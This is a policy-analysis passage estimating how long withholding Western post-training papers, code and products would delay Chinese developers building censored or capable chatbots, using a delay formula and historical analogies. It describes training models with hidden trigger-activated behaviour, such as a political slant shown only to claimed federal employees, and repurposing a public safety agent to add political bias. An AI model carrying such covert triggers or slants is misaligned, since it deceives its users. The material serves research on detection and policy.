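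But the method had side effects. As the researchers added more censored answers about Taiwan, the model also censored more questions on other Chinese subjects and skipped its reasoning more often on ordinary science questions. Supporters of preference training would expect this kind of damage. The experiment shows how little it takes to censor a finished assistant, but it doesn't show how to build one, because the starting model had already been through Alibaba's post-training.

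A developer can probably limit the damage by adding examples of similar questions that the model should answer normally. Haselhorst and colleagues did this when they built models with hidden behaviours to test their detector. They used only supervised fine-tuning, on data that was 90 percent ordinary instructions and included near misses for each behaviour. They designed one of the models to favour redistribution only when a user both claimed to work for the federal government and asked for a policy position. A sophisticated censor would want something close to this fluent political slant with a narrow trigger.

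Chinese companies could therefore have met the basic demand for censorship with filters and supervised fine-tuning, even if Western laboratories had never published research on preference training. They might have lost some precision, which matters for passing the must-answer test and for keeping users. None of these studies measured that loss, because none compared supervised fine-tuning with preference training for censoring the same model. If, for example, the supervised version refused 15 percent of the must-answer questions and the preference-trained version refused only 3 percent, that research would have given censors a substantial advantage.

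## Estimating the delay that withholding would impose

The recorded intervals allow a rough estimate of the delay that withholding would impose, although several of the inputs are guesses. The estimate is mainly useful for finding out which guesses matter.

### A formula for the delay

Start the clock when a developer wants a method and has a base model to use it on. Until both are true, the developer is not working on the method or is waiting for something else, so a paper saves little time. Then

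Delay = min(*R*, *I*, *L*) − *P*,

where

- *P* is the time the developer needs with the paper,
- *R* is the time it needs to invent the method unaided,
- *I* is the time it needs to infer the method from a released product, and
- *L* is the time it needs to get the method through people, code or model outputs.

To apply the formula:

1. Decide exactly what the laboratories withhold, and cross out every route that this closes.
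2. Estimate the time for each route that remains, and for *P*.
3. Take the shortest remaining time and subtract *P*.
4. If the result is negative, set it to zero.

A developer needs only one route to work, so secrecy adds delay only when it closes or lengthens the fastest one. Suppose that *R* is 24 months, *I* is 6, *L* is 9 and *P* is 4. The delay is two months (6 − 4). If Western laboratories stopped all leaks through former employees, *L* might rise from 9 to 20, but the delay would still be two months because the developer would learn the method from the product first.

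The formula tends to overstate the delay, for two reasons. A developer can combine routes, for example by hiring somebody who knows roughly how a product works and then testing that person's account against the product. The times are also uncertain, and a developer that tries several routes at once needs only the fastest to succeed. Suppose two routes are each equally likely to take 4 or 12 months, independently of each other. Either route alone takes 8 months on average, but the chance that both take 12 is only one in four, so a developer trying both waits an average of 6 months for the first success.

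A negative estimate of the delay means that the inputs came from different developers or different methods and don't quite match. The true delay can't be negative, because a developer with a paper can always ignore it and so is never slower than one without it. The sensible conclusion is that any delay was too small for such rough data to detect.

### RLHF with the products still on sale

Suppose that OpenAI had released ChatGPT but that no Western laboratory had published its work on RLHF. For *P*, the best available figure is the 3.5 months between ChatGPT's release and the first Chinese chat models said to use RLHF, since their developers could read the papers throughout. For *I*, the nearest thing to a measurement is the 4.3 months between o1 and DeepSeek's R1, because OpenAI showed the product and withheld the recipe. If *R* and *L* are both longer than *I*, which is an assumption, the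 delay is

4.3 − 3.5 = 0.8 months.

If inferring RLHF would have taken twice as long as inferring o1's method, the delay is 8.6 − 3.5 = 5.1 months. Doubling that one input multiplies the estimated delay by about six, because the estimate is a small difference between two larger numbers.

Borrowing *I* from another method is the weakest step. In 2024 DeepSeek had a working post-training pipeline, a strong base model and its own reinforcement learning algorithm, whereas Baidu in 2022 had a preference score but had never trained a generator against one. RLHF depends on human judgements instead of a program that checks answers, which makes a failing run harder to recognise. OpenAI had also announced that o1 used large-scale reinforcement learning. If it had launched ChatGPT without mentioning human comparisons, a competitor would have seen good answers and had to guess what method produced them.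 These differences suggest that *I* for RLHF would have been longer than 4.3 months.

The delay could also have been shorter. R1 was comparable to o1, while the first ERNIE Bot was clearly worse than ChatGPT, so a Chinese company could have launched something as good as ERNIE Bot before it fully understood OpenAI's method. Distillation could have replaced some of the work, too.

The delay also depends heavily on which papers are withheld. If OpenAI had withheld only InstructGPT, Chinese researchers could still have read the 2017 paper on learning from human preferences, OpenAI's later work on language models and Anthropic's paper of April 2022, so the delay would have been close to zero. The estimates here assume that all of these papers were withheld, which would have required at least OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic to agree on secrecy, starting five years before there was a product to protect.

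*P* is uncertain too. Baidu may have begun serious work before ChatGPT appeared, in which case it needed more than 3.5 months. But DeepSeek also began its work before o1 appeared, so both inputs are probably too short, and the errors partly cancel in the subtraction.

The Soviet hydrogen bomb is a much slower example of a rival working from a visible result. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Holloway, a historian of the Soviet nuclear programme, says that the United States tested a hydrogen bomb in November 1952, but Soviet officials weren't sure the explosion was thermonuclear. They learned more from the American tests of spring 1954, when aircraft collected radioactive debris. The Soviet Union tested its own two-stage design in November 1955. Shortly before that test, the leading Soviet scientists wrote in a letter that they didn't know whether the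 Americans had had the same idea, but thought so because of the size of the American explosions. Holloway concludes that the Soviet scientists worked out the design themselves, but that competition with the United States kept it from being totally independent.

The table shows how the estimate for RLHF changes with the case that supplies *I*. *P* is 3.5 months throughout.

| Source of *I* | *I* in months | Delay in months |
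|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's R1-Lite-Preview, after o1 | 2.3 | 0 |
| DeepSeek's R1, after o1 | 4.3 | 0.8 |
| RoseTTAFold, after AlphaFold 2 | 7 | 3.5 |
| Twice R1's time (assumed) | 8.6 | 5.1 |
| Soviet two-stage hydrogen bomb, after the 1954 tests | about 18 | about 14.5 |

The last row is a poor guide to software, because the Soviet scientists had to build and explode a device to find out whether they were right, while a company that guesses wrongly about RLHF loses a training run. The other rows are more relevant and give a delay of between zero and about five months.

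These figures leave out *L*. An experienced recruit might have brought *L* below 3.5 months, which would have reduced the delay to zero. Nobody knows whether a Chinese company could have found one in the winter of 2022, when few people had trained a large model with RLHF.

### Withholding code, data and weights as well

The only detailed attempt to quantify the effect of missing code and data concerns GPT-3, the base model that OpenAI described in a May 2020 paper. For Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, written in late 2022, Ben Cottier studied nine models, including GPT-3, and consulted about 30 experts. Two of the projects had tried to replicate GPT-3. EleutherAI, an independent research collective, worked on its code for over a year but produced a much smaller model, GPT-NeoX-20B. Meta succeeded with OPT-175B in May 2022, two years after OpenAI's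 paper.

Cottier estimated how much sooner or later these projects would have finished if different information had been public.

| Information | Developer | Estimated effect | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's hyperparameters, which OpenAI published | EleutherAI | Saved two weeks | Zero to six weeks |
| Training code, which OpenAI did not publish | EleutherAI | Would have saved two months | One to six months |
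| Training code, which OpenAI did not publish | Meta | Would have saved two weeks | One to six weeks |
| Large datasets and the code to process them, which were not available | EleutherAI | Would have saved four weeks | One to ten weeks |

Hyperparameters are settings that a developer chooses before a training run, such as how far each update moves the model's parameters. EleutherAI copied OpenAI's because it couldn't afford to search for its own. In his summary, Cottier estimates that this saved one month, with an interval of zero to three months, but his fuller account gives the two weeks shown in the table. He also estimates that publishing the hyperparameters of a model like OpenAI's saves someone else 8 percent of the computing cost of replicating it, with an interval of 1 to 20 percent.

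The difference between EleutherAI and Meta is the most useful result for the Chinese case. The same missing code delayed volunteers about four times as long as it delayed a large company with experienced engineers. Baidu, Alibaba and ByteDance resemble Meta more than EleutherAI, although in 2022 none of them had much experience with RLHF in particular.

These are informed guesses, and Cottier warns that he has little confidence in many of his numbers. They also apply imperfectly to post-training. He found that the main obstacles to replicating GPT-3 were computing power and then skilled people. Post-training needs far less compute, so missing information could account for a larger share of the total time. But needing less compute also makes missing information easier to recover, since a developer that doesn't know the right drift penalty can try ten of them. EleutherAI could not have trained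 ten versions of a 20-billion-parameter model from scratch. Preference data also has no close equivalent in pre-training, because a company has to recruit and instruct people to compare answers, whereas EleutherAI could collect text from the web.

Cottier's figures for code also assume that the developer already has the paper. They show what code adds to a published description, so they can help estimate the effect of closing repositories, but not of withholding the description.

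Missing code lengthened the GPT-3 projects by half a month for a company like Meta and two months for a group like EleutherAI. If missing code and data would have lengthened the task of inferring RLHF from ChatGPT by the same amount, *I* rises from 4.3 months to between 4.8 and 6.3, and the delay rises from 0.8 months to between 1.3 and 2.8. If *I* was really 8.6 months before this addition, the delay becomes 5.6 to 7.1 months.

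This calculation excludes the effect of withholding open model weights from developers that relied on them. Without LLaMA, the Fudan team would first have had to find another base model, adding to the estimated delay. Baidu and Zhipu AI had their own base models, so withholding weights would have delayed them much less.

### If there had been no product to learn from

Without Western post-training papers or products such as ChatGPT, Chinese developers would have nothing to infer the method from and nobody abroad to hire. That leaves only *R*, which has not been measured because no Chinese group is known to have invented RLHF unaided.

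Cottier's estimate of a similar delay in pre-training is a starting point. He thinks that if OpenAI had not published its papers on GPT-3 and scaling laws, another developer would have discovered either GPT-3's capabilities or the scaling laws after six months, with an interval of 1 to 18 months. His estimate is for any other developer, and the obvious candidates were Google and DeepMind. Chinese developers alone would presumably have taken longer. To invent the post-training stack, they would also have had to discover a procedure with several parts, whereas much of the discovery behind GPT-3 was that a larger version of a known design works much better.

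Public-key cryptography is a rare case in which one group kept an invention secret and another later made it independently. It lets anyone use a published key to encrypt a message that only the holder of the matching private key can decrypt. James Ellis of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, had the idea in 1970 but could not see how to implement it. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson found another in 1974. GCHQ kept the work secret until 1997. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published Williamson's method in 1976, and three researchers in the United States described Cocks's method, which became the RSA system, in 1977. According to a U.S. Department of Defense biography of Diffie, he and Hellman did not know about the British work. Schneier reports in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* that experts believe GCHQ's account.

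The lag between secret and public invention was thus six years for the idea, four for Cocks's method and two for Williamson's. Applied to RLHF, these lags give very different dates depending on what counts as the original invention. If it is the InstructGPT paper, a four-year lag ends in March 2026, three years after Baidu launched ERNIE Bot. If it is the 2017 paper on human preferences, a six-year lag ends in June 2023, only three months after the launch.

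These lags start at the first invention rather than when the second group began looking, so they are not strictly values of *R*. GCHQ's secret also had no visible effect, so outsiders had no sign that a solution existed. The case is therefore a good match for a world without ChatGPT, but not for one in which only the papers are missing.

The Soviet atomic bomb project shows that seeing a result achieved can lead a developer to give it much higher priority. A British report of July 1941 concluded that a bomb would need about 25 pounds of enriched uranium and that Britain could build one within a few years. A Soviet agent got the report to Moscow that October. In Holloway's account, Soviet officials did nothing with it, partly because the German army was approaching and partly because Lavrentiy Beria, the secret police chief, suspected a trap. Stalin approved a small project in September 1942.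 As late as May 1945, its leaders were asking for only about 400 more people for their main laboratory. Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin made the bomb a crash programme, and by 1951 it employed over 600,000 people, many of them mining uranium.

Soviet officials had a credible technical report for almost four years before they gave the project high priority. The Chinese response to the InstructGPT paper was similarly slow. Without ChatGPT, Chinese companies might have started work much later. The formula omits this extra delay, which could easily be longer than the delay it includes.

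Several people also estimated how much time the stolen American secrets saved the Soviet Union. The newspaper report *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy* says that Gordon Dean, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, told an interviewer in 1950 that the physicist Klaus Fuchs had sped up the Soviet bomb by one to two years. *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), by the congressional Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, put the contribution of Fuchs and three others at 18 months or more, reasoning that the American project would have been at least that far ahead if it had known early in the war what the Soviet Union had learned by the end of 1945. The committee also said that the Soviet Union might have succeeded unaided. The Carnegie Corporation (1995) reports a vaguer estimate from Holloway, that the secrets saved "months or even years".

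These estimates apply to the case in which products stay on sale, because Soviet scientists knew from Hiroshima that an atomic bomb could work. They also come from an industrial project that was short of uranium. Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific head, thought that finding a hundred tons of uranium oxide in Germany had saved a year on the first experimental reactor. The percentage increase in time may therefore carry over to software better than the number of months. The Soviet Union took four years after Hiroshima with the stolen designs, so another one to two years would have been an increase of 25 to 50 percent. The same increase on Baidu's 3.5 months is 0.9 to 1.8 months. This is close to the estimate from o1, but both calculations are crude and may agree by chance.

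If *R* is between 12 and 48 months in the case without products, and *P* is still 3.5 months, the delay is between 8.5 and 44.5 months. The lower value of *R* is Cottier's central estimate for GPT-3, doubled because only Chinese developers count here, and the upper value is the lag between Cocks and RSA. Baidu's progress by August 2022 favours the lower half of the range for the delay, but its researchers might not have got so far without Western papers.

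### A simple censored chatbot and a capable assistant

The RLHF estimates apply to a capable assistant. A chatbot that only has to avoid forbidden subjects can use filters and supervised fine-tuning instead. A developer with a base model already has most of the code for fine-tuning and mainly needs people to write the examples.

No record gives separate times for such a chatbot, so every input here is an assumption. Suppose a developer needs 2 months with the papers, 2.5 months if it has seen a Western chatbot but no papers, and 5 months if it has seen neither. Withholding the papers then delays it by half a month, and removing the products as well raises the delay to three months. To allow for error, the table also doubles *I* and *R*, as the RLHF estimate did for *I*.

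| What Western laboratories withhold | Simple censored chatbot, delay in months | Capable assistant trained with RLHF, delay in months |
|---|---|---|
| Papers only | 0.5 to 3 (all inputs assumed) | 0.8 to 5.1 (*I* borrowed from o1; doubling assumed) |
| Papers, code, data and weights | 0.5 to 3 (all inputs assumed) | 1.3 to 7.1 (effect of missing code assumed from GPT-3) |
| Papers and products | 3 to 8 (all inputs assumed) | 8.5 to 44.5 (*R* assumed) |

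The simple chatbot has the same delay in the first two rows because its developer would gain little from someone else's training code. The delay is also short in the last row because supervised fine-tuning is easy to think of.

The ranges have no stated probability, and the true value could lie outside them, so they are more useful for comparison. Removing products from sale would delay either system, the crude chatbot or the capable assistant, more than removing papers would. Any kind of secrecy would probably delay the crude chatbot less than the capable assistant. This weakens the case for withholding, since most of what researchers have found in Chinese models so far is crude censorship.

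Readers can replace any of the assumptions with their own. If a Chinese company would have needed a full year to infer RLHF from ChatGPT, withholding papers alone would have imposed a delay of 8.5 months, which a laboratory might consider worthwhile. But anyone who assumes a full year would have to explain why RLHF should take almost three times as long to work out as o1's method did.

### Withholding a method now

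Withholding can now delay only methods that nobody has published yet. Chinese researchers already have copies of the published papers, so deleting the originals would leave *P* unchanged and cause no delay.

A laboratory also can't publish a paper and keep it only from Chinese readers. It could circulate the paper privately among Western companies, but hundreds of people would then know the method, and some would change jobs. Limiting circulation would also exclude most Western academics, who might have improved the method or found its flaws. DPO, for example, came from Stanford researchers who could read OpenAI's work.

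A laboratory should also include in the formula the time until someone else publishes something similar. When several groups are close to finding a method, as with GRPO and RLOO, this may well be the shortest time in the formula.

Delaying a paper is a milder option than withholding it. Cottier estimates that OpenAI held back the GPT-3 paper for four months and that DeepMind held back its paper on Gopher, a similar model, for nine. Both did so partly to slow access to a powerful model, and he thinks both probably succeeded to a significant extent. If a paper appears *D* months after a developer first wants the method, the formula becomes

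Delay = min(*R*, *I*, *L*, *D* + *P*) − *P*,

so the delay can never exceed *D*. The timing matters as much as the length. If OpenAI had held back the InstructGPT paper for nine months, it would have come out at about the time of ChatGPT's release, just as Chinese companies began to want it. *D* would have been close to zero, and they would have lost little beyond the chance to read it early. To have much effect, OpenAI would have had to keep the paper back for months after ChatGPT became famous.

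Developers already withhold some findings for commercial reasons. In 2022 Cottier was 70 percent confident that the three leading developers would become more closed about their language models, and OpenAI's handling of o1 fits that forecast. He was less hopeful about persuading laboratories to withhold findings for safety reasons. He guessed that private discussions among leading researchers had a 20 percent chance, with an interval of 1 to 50 percent, of stopping one major insight a year from being published. He counted an insight as major if it cut the compute needed for a given performance to about a third.

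AI systems may shorten all of these times. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), an August study from the Anthropic Fellows Program, had AI agents post-train a model to reduce failures such as deception and sycophancy. The agents proposed training methods and data, and tried to improve scores on several safety benchmarks at once while largely preserving the model's general ability. They succeeded on all ten failures studied. Their best methods also worked on a benchmark the researchers had held back and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

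For comparison, 28 experienced researchers each had up to eight hours to devise a method for the same benchmarks. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one, while the human researchers closed 20 percent. If a model started at 60 out of 100, the agents would have raised its score to 94 and the researchers to 68. Giving the agents human ideas to start from did not improve their results.

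The comparison favours the agents, which could test and revise their methods, whereas the people had to submit theirs without seeing results. The agents were also language models, presumably trained on much of the published alignment literature. Their success is therefore weak evidence that anyone could have reinvented RLHF without that literature. It is better evidence that a developer with agents like these may need only days or weeks to find a substitute for an unpublished improvement to a known technique.

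A censor could plausibly use these agents. They needed a measurable target, and China's national standard supplies one, with one bank of questions that a model must refuse and another that it must answer. Raising both scores without damaging the model is much like the task in the study. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) has already released a similar agent to the public, which fine-tunes models to reduce safety failures, including political bias, with little human help. Someone who wanted more political bias would have to change what the agent measures, which is probably easier than building the agent.

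Agents may help less with subtle steering. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much alignment research consists of fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise, so agents may produce convincing work with errors that neither they nor people notice. A censor who wants a model to mislead its users subtly across thousands of unforeseen subjects has the same problem, because he can't reliably check whether he has succeeded with any question bank.

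The effect on delay depends on who has the agents. If agents halve every duration in the formula, they also halve the delay, and the estimate for withholding papers falls from 0.8–5.1 months to 0.4–2.6 months. If only Western laboratories had good agents, a withheld method would stay out of Chinese developers' reach for as long as before. That probably wouldn't last, since Chinese developers already use Claude despite the restrictions. Agents could also make *R* shorter than *I*. A competitor might then reach a result sooner by asking its own agents than by studying another laboratory's model, even if that laboratory hid both the paper and the product.
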